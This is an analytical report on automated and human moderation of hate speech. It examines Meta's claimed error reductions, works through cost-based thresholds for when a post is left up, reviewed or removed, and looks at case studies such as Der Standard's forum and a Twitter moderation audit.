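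In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned "future prisoner", a jibe at the rival candidate, into "future president". A moderation system working from that translation would mistake the insult for praise, but the complaint doesn't show that Meta's moderation models rely on translations. Meta blamed technical errors and told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta evidently still considers a person the better safeguard when a mistake would do serious harm.

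Ordinary users get less attention. According to Constantin's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026), users who are wrongly banned can often appeal only to AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise in March to keep people involved in such appeals. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, wrote that users often can't appeal or find the procedure "opaque, impractical or unavailable" (quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI*, 2026). The EU's DSA bars platforms from deciding such complaints by software alone.

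### What Meta's 13% and 10% could mean

Meta told the *Guardian* that, in its latest tests, the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. If this is true of hate speech, replacing the reviewers would reduce missed hate and possibly wrongful removal as well, whereas moving a threshold can't reduce both. A 13% drop in wrongful removals from the level in the third quarter of 2025 would spare almost 7 million posts every three months.

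What the claim says about over-blocking depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 flagged posts, of which 3,000 break the rules. They find 2,400 of these and wrongly remove 300 harmless posts. An AI system that finds 10% more violations would find 2,640. Three different results are then compatible with "13% fewer mistakes":

| | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed |
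|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 600 | 300 |
| AI, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | 360 | 261 |
| AI, if it means the share of removals that are wrong | 360 | 283 |
| AI, if it means all wrong decisions | 360 | 423 |

In the last row, the AI makes 783 wrong decisions instead of 900, or 13% fewer, but removes 41% more harmless posts. Both the employees' complaints about wrongful removals and Meta's claim about total errors would then be correct. Meta's wording fits the first two readings better. A confusion matrix would show which reading is correct.

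### How a better average can hide worse results in German

An average also combines very different kinds of post. In this invented example, people and an AI system judge the same 100,000 posts:

| | Posts | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and spam | 60,000 | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Other posts | 39,000 | 3,800 | 3,600 |
| German posts with possible implicit hate | 1,000 | 200 | 300 |
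| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the German posts. German posts are only 1% of the total, so they hardly affect the average. The average would be the same if the AI made only 100 mistakes on the German posts and 3,800 on the "other" ones. We therefore can't tell from Meta's figure whether German users are better or worse off.

Meta's results suggest that the differences between categories are large. If the system for sexual solicitation made over 60% fewer mistakes and the average improvement is 13%, other categories must have improved by less than 13%, and some may have got worse. The comparison is rough, because Meta published the 60% figure in March and may have measured it differently.

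Implicit hate in German may be one of the weaker categories for Meta's AI systems, because it is rare in training data and recognising it often requires knowing a German allusion or seeing the post above. However, Meta says that the systems can adapt to regional code words and slang, and the *HICC* test found that language models recognised more hateful German posts when they could read the earlier conversation. A platform has that conversation on its servers, while a contractor with a long queue may not have time to read it. The models may therefore do better than hurried reviewers on some German posts and worse on others.

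Even a breakdown by language would need enough posts in each language to distinguish a real difference from chance. If reviewers are wrong about 9% of 10,000 posts, a 13% reduction means 783 mistakes instead of 900, a difference too large to be due to chance. With 500 German posts, it would mean 39 mistakes instead of 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

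To count mistakes, Meta must first decide which verdict it will treat as correct for each post. This is usually simple for a fake shop but often isn't for hate speech, as the relabelling of the HOCON34k newspaper comments showed.

Even a second review by specialists may not settle a case. *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation* (Mukherjee, 2024) describes two posts from Germany and Poland that Meta had left up. After the Oversight Board took up the cases, Meta's policy experts reviewed both posts again and confirmed the original decisions. A model that left these posts up would be marked right or wrong depending on whose verdicts the test used.

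According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on earlier decisions by human reviewers in appeals. If the reference answers also come from such decisions, the models get credit for copying the reviewers' mistakes. Fine-tuned models probably had the same advantage in the GermEval competitions.

The comparison also has to use the same posts for models and reviewers. Since at least May 2025, Meta has used language models to take clearly harmless posts out of the reviewers' queue. This leaves the reviewers with harder posts, so they will make more mistakes per hundred, however good they are. Comparing their error rate with that of models working on easier posts would be unfair. In its statement, Meta doesn't say whether the models and reviewers judged the same posts, or whether the reviewers were contractors with a few seconds for each post or experts with more time.

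It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and by June had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The *Financial Times* reported the 13% and 10% in June, and Meta gave the same two numbers in November as the result of its "latest tests". Two different models could score the same by chance, or Meta may have been quoting an old result.

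Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure how common rule-breaking content is, and says that its next reports will reflect this. If the measuring system and the moderating system both fail to recognise the same coded word, the hate stays online and is missing from the statistics. To detect such shared mistakes, German speakers would have to label a random sample of posts without seeing the AI's classification, as annotators did for the Twitter audit.

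### The Oversight Board and the EFF

The Oversight Board broadly welcomed Meta's plans in March. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and the Board's other two co-chairs saw possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which are common forms of implicit hate. They urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures.

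On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies can use language models for moderation while respecting human rights. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for evidence on how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could audit them. It also asks about appeals and languages with little training data.

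The Board may be able to check some of Meta's claims because it has had early access to the company's new system. However, that access is confidential, and the Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, so its report may not include German error rates.

CyberWell (2026), an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, says in its submission to the inquiry that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with many followers that repeatedly spread hateful content. A test that scores one post at a time can't measure this inconsistency, and an ambiguous post may look harmless until someone reads the rest of the account.

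The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, goes further than the Board. In July 2026 it recommended that automated tools help human moderators rather than replace them, for example by flagging posts and deciding which ones people read first. It also wants people to decide appeals, companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, and lawmakers to avoid rules that in effect force platforms to automate. In its history of automated moderation, EFF accepts that AI can spare moderators some horrific material and might become more accurate, though it considers the gain in accuracy unproven.

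Some of EFF's evidence comes from leaked Meta documents from 2020, according to which software for detecting terrorist content had incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This is a good reason to check each language separately, but the technology is older, so the figure is a poor guide to the error rate of a language model in 2026.

EFF and Meta also apply different standards. Meta says it will use a new system once it consistently performs better than existing methods. EFF endorses the Santa Clara Principles, guidelines under which platforms should automate removals only if they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes than a poor reviewer can pass Meta's test and fail EFF's. If people are wrong about 30% of German posts with possible implicit hate, for example, a model with 13% fewer mistakes is still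 wrong about 26%.

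## How human moderators and detection software can share the work

Software can make the decision on a post itself or only choose which posts a moderator reads next. A moderator who reads a flagged post can prevent a wrongful removal, but can do nothing about a hateful post that the software never flagged. Operators therefore have to decide which posts moderators read as well as who makes the final decision.

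### Arrangements in use

In the most cautious arrangement, the software scores every post, moderators read the highest-scoring ones first, and no post is removed until a person has decided. X seems to work largely this way. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), a study on protecting moderators, X's transparency report for 2024 shows that the platform automatically handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech.

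Other operators let software act on clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation* (2023) found that professional moderators delete clearly problematic comments, partly by automatic means, but use interactive or motivational techniques for "gray area" comments. The moderators wanted better technology but thought it could not handle comments that depend heavily on context. Even cases that look clear may not be. In the Twitter audit, most tweets containing explicit calls for killing were not genuine violent hate.

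In a spot check, people reread a random sample of the software's decisions. If they reread 1,000 deletions and find 100 mistakes, about 10% of all deletions are wrong, give or take two percentage points. But only those 100 posts are restored. The DSA also requires platforms to review complaints, which can help any user who objects but doesn't measure the error rate.

ALAIT recommends that AI not make final decisions that affect users' fundamental rights, yet it accepts spot checks as a minimum. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody spot-checks a deleted post and its author doesn't complain, the software's decision is final.

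### How Der Standard moderates its forum

A decision by KommAustria, Austria's media regulator, describes how Der Standard moderated its forum in the first half of 2024. Users wrote 40,000 to 50,000 posts a day. A program called the Foromat checked each post before publication and released about 75% within seconds, and moderators read the rest.

The Foromat learned from the moderators' decisions and estimated whether a post was likely to break the forum's rules. It also calculated a kind of "karma" for each user from their earlier released and deleted posts. Editors and moderators could send every post in a particular forum to manual review, and moderators checked any post that a reader reported.

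Moderators read at least 70,000 posts a week and the newspaper deleted about 13,000, so the moderators must have released more than 80% of what they read. If the Foromat had deleted the posts it passed to them, it would have removed at least 57,000 acceptable posts a week, which were instead published after a delay.

The arrangement also had weaknesses. Users with good karma could more easily get a hateful post published at once, while those with bad karma were more likely to have to wait. When moderators deleted a post, the system also deleted the other posts in the thread so that they wouldn't appear out of context, which meant one wrong decision could remove several people's comments.

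KommAustria found that the publisher had broken the DSA. In its notices, the publisher hadn't told users whether automated tools were involved, which rule they had broken and why, or how they could challenge the decision. The publisher had argued that it used software only to sort the posts and that it couldn't explain so many deletions in detail. In July 2024 it reported that it had changed the notices.

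### When to leave, review or remove a post

According to the publisher, Der Standard's software never deleted a post by itself. Another operator might allow automatic deletion when the software's confidence score is very high. How high it should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how much work a review takes.

Suppose a wrongful removal costs 4, missed hate costs 6 and a review costs 1, in arbitrary units, and that reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that a post is hateful, the average costs are:

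Leave: 6p

Review: 1

Remove: 4 × (1 − p)

Removing the post has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if 4 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 0.75. Leaving it up has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if 6p is less than 1, which means p is below about 0.17. Between these values, a person should read the post. At a probability of 0.5, for example, the expected loss is 3 for leaving the post up, 2 for removing it and 1 for reviewing it.

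Without reviewers, the operator would remove every post with a probability of hate above 0.4 and leave up the rest. Reviewers therefore prevent wrongful removals between 0.4 and 0.75 and missed hate between 0.17 and 0.4. At 0.4, leaving a post up and removing it both have an expected cost of 2.4, so a review that cost more than that would never be worthwhile.

Suppose a review costs c, a missed hate post costs M and a wrongful removal costs F. The operator should leave a post up if its estimated probability of being hate speech is below c / M, remove it if that probability is above 1 − c / F, and send it to a moderator otherwise.

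These costs are value judgements, and users may see them differently from operators. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 160 social media users about a fictional platform's decisions on 40 English tweets, half of them hateful. Participants minded the moderation of a harmless tweet more than missed hate. If the operator swaps the costs of 4 and 6 to reflect this, it should remove posts only when the probability of hate is above 0.83 and leave them up when it is below 0.25. But the participants judged as onlookers, and the people attacked in such tweets might well disagree.

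### What happens when the scores are wrong

The rule works only if the scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the posts with a score of 0.8 are hateful. If only 50% of them are, removing them without review causes an average loss of 2 per post, twice the loss from reviewing them.

The error can be particularly large if half the posts in the training data were hateful. A score of 0.9 may correctly indicate a 90% probability of hate in that data, but in a forum where 1% of posts are hateful, only about 8% of otherwise similar posts with that score would be hateful. The rule would leave these posts up, while an operator who read the score as a 90% probability would delete them. In this forum, a post would need a score of about 0.95 to justify a review and 0.997 to justify automatic removal.

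Lammerts and colleagues adjusted their models' confidence scores to match how often the models were right. For three models, they then calculated the score above which a platform should accept the model's decision. For all three, this threshold was much higher on posts from unfamiliar sources than on posts like those in the training data. A newspaper that buys a ready-made system should therefore send more posts to reviewers at first. It can check the scores by having moderators read a few hundred posts that scored around 0.8 and seeing whether about 80% are hateful.

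### What happens when reviewers are wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too, which adds to the cost of a review. If they miss a share m of hateful posts and wrongly remove a share w of harmless ones, the average cost is:

Review: 1 + 6mp + 4w × (1 − p)

The table shows how the thresholds move if both error rates are the same:

| Reviewers' error rate | Leave below | Remove without review above |
|---|---|---|
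| 0% | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 29% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When reviewers make mistakes about 29% of the time, a review is no longer worth its cost for any post. This is why Meta's claim that its models make fewer mistakes than people matters. However, an operator with poor reviewers can also train them better or give them more time, and the table does not include the cost of doing so.

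Three people could also review each post and decide by majority vote, like the voting models in the GermEval competition. This can cut an error rate of 10% to 2.8% if their mistakes are unrelated. But the two extra reviews cost 2, while for a post with a probability of 0.4 they reduce the expected cost of mistakes by only about 0.35. They would be worthwhile if both kinds of mistake cost about six times as much as assumed here. Triple review therefore makes more sense for suspending an account than for deleting an ordinary comment.

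### What a review queue would achieve on Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated a queue for a whole day of tweets. It worked like this:

1. The best available model for each language gave every tweet a score for hate.
2. The team multiplied the score by the logarithm of one plus the number of early reactions. This moved popular tweets up the queue without letting a few viral ones crowd out the rest.
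3. Reviewers worked through the queue from the top. Three people read each tweet, and each person read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day.
4. The team assumed that Twitter would act on every hateful tweet the reviewers reached. It then calculated the share of all reactions to hateful tweets that this would have prevented, as a measure of exposure.

Ranking by popularity helps because a small share of hateful tweets receives most of the reactions. In the first ten minutes, two thirds of them received no reactions, while 11% received 80% of the reactions. But by the time a popular tweet reaches the top of the queue, people have already reacted to it, so popularity is a useful measure only if early reactions predict the later ones that moderators can still prevent.

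To estimate Twitter's moderation capacity, the audit team used the numbers of moderators that X reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. With this staffing, moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across six languages. They would have noticeably reduced exposure in English, French and German but prevented almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

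Preventing 80% of exposure to German-language hate speech would cost about USD 21 million a year. At the assumed wage, this would pay for roughly 470 reviewer positions filled every day of the year. The reviewers would read about 125,000 German tweets a day, each three times.

Hertie School's *Human-AI collaboration could improve the protection of social media users* (2025), a report on a talk about early results, said that a relatively small team could deal with much of the hate on Twitter. The later paper estimates that preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take a large team, with 21,665 moderator positions. Their wages would be about USD 400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

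### Why 3.2% and 10% are compatible

About half of the hateful tweets in the audit were in the top 3.2% by score. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets required reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. The easiest cases are at the top of the ranking, so reviewers have to read more and more harmless tweets to find each further hateful one.

Under the cost estimate, reviewers would read 125,000 of the 1.3 million German tweets posted each day. This share, almost 10%, also matches HateDay's figure, so the USD 21 million is roughly what the workload HateDay describes would cost.

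However, the USD 21 million is the cost of preventing 80% of exposure. Catching 80% of German hateful tweets, whether or not anyone reacted to them, would cost USD 13.6 million and require reviewing only about 6% of tweets. HateDay's share may be higher partly because it also counts political hate, which was overrepresented among the tweets that models ranked too low.

For German, the exposure target costs more than catching 80% of hateful tweets, although across all eight languages it costs only about half as much. The audit team explains the general pattern by the few popular tweets that account for most exposure, but this doesn't explain the German exception. Some popular German hate may have received low scores. The difference could also be due to chance, because the margin of error for the exposure target runs from USD 8 million to USD 30 million.

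To catch 80% of German hateful tweets, reviewers would read about 82,000 tweets a day and find 2,600 hateful ones. About 3% of the tweets they read would be hateful, far below the 17% probability at which a review became worthwhile in the earlier example. An operator who weighed missed tweets and reviews as in that example would leave most of the queue unread. Reading it all makes sense only if missing a hateful tweet is more than 30 times as bad as having to review a tweet. Having each tweet read three times costs about 45 US cents, or about USD 14 per hateful tweet found. Whether that is expensive depends on how much harm the tweet would have done.

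### Wages, speed and accuracy

The German estimate depends heavily on how many people read each tweet and how fast:

| Readings per tweet | Tweets per hour | Cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Cost of catching 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | USD 3.4 million | USD 2.3 million |
| 1 | 100 | USD 6.9 million | USD 4.5 million |
| 3 | 200 | USD 10.3 million | USD 6.8 million |
| 3 | 100 | USD 20.7 million | USD 13.6 million |

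The audit team calls its main cost estimate an upper bound because platforms often use only one reviewer. In the supplement, the team calls the same estimate a lower bound because it leaves out management, training and equipment. The true cost could therefore be higher or lower.

The assumed German wage of USD 15.15 an hour was about EUR 14.40 at the 2022 exchange rate, only slightly above Germany's 2026 minimum wage of EUR 13.90. A platform that wants experienced reviewers would probably have to pay more. It would also need extra staff to cover weekends, holidays and sick leave. If each employee works 210 days a year, filling 470 positions every day takes more than 800 people.

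At 100 tweets an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. That is enough time for a short insult, but may not be for a reply that makes sense only after reading the conversation. Ranking tweets better would save more time than reading them faster. Tonneau and colleagues point out that platforms can use the conversation, the user's history and reports from other users, which the public models they tested did not have.

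The audit team compares the USD 21 million cost of moderation with the NetzDG's maximum fine of EUR 50 million (about USD 52.5 million) and concludes that moderation is the rational choice for a platform. This holds only if the platform expects regulators to impose such fines. If it saw a 10% chance of the maximum fine each year, the expected fine would be about USD 5 million, much less than the cost of moderation. The same reasoning applies to fines under the DSA.

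The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers recognise all the hate they see. In the audit team's check, a majority vote among the annotators would have missed 40% of the hateful tweets. If reviewers did no better, and their queue contained 80% of all hateful tweets, they would remove only 48% of the total.

The simulation also doesn't count harmless tweets that reviewers remove by mistake. The German queue for catching 80% of hateful tweets contains about 79,000 harmless ones. If reviewers wrongly removed 1% of these, they would delete 790 harmless tweets a day. At 3.3%, they would delete as many harmless tweets as there are hateful ones in the queue. Even that would be far better than having software delete the whole queue, but reviewers must be very accurate when hate is rare.

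### Reviewers who disagree

Training improves agreement between annotators but does not eliminate disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues had their annotators practise on batches of 100 posts until agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. In the larger audit, which also used trained annotators, Fleiss's kappa averaged only 0.50 across all samples. Part of the difference may be due to the practice posts, which came from existing hate speech datasets and so probably contained more hate.

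Paasch-Colberg, Strippel and colleagues interviewed 20 community managers about how they deal with hate comments. The researchers group the influences on moderation decisions into four levels: the individual, the profession, the organisation and society. Even if a newspaper writes clearer guidelines, its moderators will still draw on different experiences when they judge a doubtful comment.

Clear rules are particularly important for people who write about hate they have suffered. The audit team cites a 2024 study by Cinoo Lee and colleagues, which found that both people and software silence users who share encounters with racism. Having a person make the decision therefore doesn't guarantee that counter-speech will stay online, though reframing the moderation guidelines showed promise as a remedy.

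Disagreement can also be a sign that a comment needs another look. The audit team found many of its hateful tweets by rechecking those that only one annotator had marked as hateful. A newspaper could have two moderators read a sample of comments and send those they disagree on to a senior colleague. This takes less work than having three people read every comment, but it doesn't find comments that both moderators misjudge.

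### Deference, time pressure and distress

A reviewer who knows that the software has flagged a post may simply accept the flag. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions and thought less independently. If reviewers automatically accepted the flag for one in ten of the 79,000 harmless tweets in the German queue, 7,900 harmless tweets would be removed, three times the number of hateful tweets in the queue.

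Reviewers are probably more likely to approve wrong flags when the software is more accurate. If 95% of the flags were right, reviewers would quickly get into the habit of agreeing and would rarely notice the other 5%. On Twitter, about 97% of the flagged tweets would be harmless, so reviewers would soon learn to distrust the flags and might start overlooking real hate.

ALAIT recommends training moderators not to trust the software's warnings blindly. A newspaper can test whether its moderators do so by showing the same comments to two randomly chosen groups of them, with the software's score visible to only one group. If that group deletes more of the harmless comments with high scores, the newspaper should hide the score until moderators have decided whether to delete a comment.

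*Power Echoes* notes that high workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. Der Standard's moderators checked a quarter of posts, which at 100 posts an hour would fill 13 to 16 eight-hour shifts a day. The audit team cites an experiment by Calabrese and colleagues (2024) in which structured explanations made moderators faster. But if the software writes the explanation, moderators may also accept a wrong flag more readily.

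The audit team hid four known examples of hate or other forbidden content in every batch of 2,500 tweets to check that its annotators were paying attention. Annotators who missed any of them had to relabel the whole batch. A platform could use the same method to notice when reviewers are getting tired, though it would need more test posts to measure how many mistakes each person makes.

Lammerts and colleagues also warn that constant exposure to hate can cause mental health problems in reviewers, and possibly even self-harm. In the German queue for catching 80% of hateful tweets, a person who reads 800 tweets a day would see about 25 hateful ones, as well as many insults. Having three people read each tweet improves accuracy but exposes more people to hate.

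Software can reduce some of the burden on moderators. According to ALAIT, it can blur disturbing images and censor offensive language. *HateBuffer* studies a similar approach, in which software modifies hateful text before moderators read it. Moderators would still need access to the original, because a softened insult could look acceptable.

Automating moderation decisions shifts some of the distress to the people who label hateful posts to train the software, so replacing moderators may only make the harm less visible. ALAIT reports that platforms often leave this labelling to poorly paid workers in the Global South who have little protection against psychological harm.

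### Hate that never reaches a reviewer

However accurate moderators are, they can't catch hateful posts that never reach their queue. In the German example, about 600 hateful tweets a day would score too low to enter it. Tonneau and colleagues found that tweets on which annotators had disagreed were especially common among the hate that models ranked too low. The software is therefore less likely to pass on ambiguous posts, where human judgement is most useful.

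Software can keep missing coded insults even if it learns from moderators' decisions, as Der Standard's Foromat did, because moderators correct its decisions on the posts in their queue but not on the insults it has let through. Readers can report some of these, but they may not recognise a new code word either, and those who agree with the comment are unlikely to report it.

Random sampling doesn't depend on reports from readers or the software's scores. It removes very little hate, since 10,000 randomly chosen German tweets from outside the moderation queue would include only about five hateful ones. But a single new code word found this way can help the operator find many similar posts and retrain the software. For a heated topic, a newspaper can also have moderators read every comment before publication, as Der Standard's system allowed.

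### Showing a post to fewer people

The audit team suggests that platforms could reduce a post's visibility instead of deleting it. This would limit exposure to hate while doing less damage to free expression when the decision is wrong.

Suppose it reduces both kinds of harm to a quarter, so that restricting a harmless post costs 1 instead of 4 and a hateful post still does 1.5 of harm instead of 6. The average cost is then:

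Reduce visibility: 1 × (1 − p) + 1.5p

Where a moderator is available, an accurate review is slightly better than reducing a post's visibility at any probability of hate speech above zero. Without a moderator, reducing visibility is better than leaving the post up when that probability is above about 0.18, and better than deleting it when the probability is below about 0.67. Reducing visibility is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while a post waits for review.

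Users may not notice that fewer people can see their post, so they are less likely to complain about a mistake unless the platform tells them, as the DSA requires.
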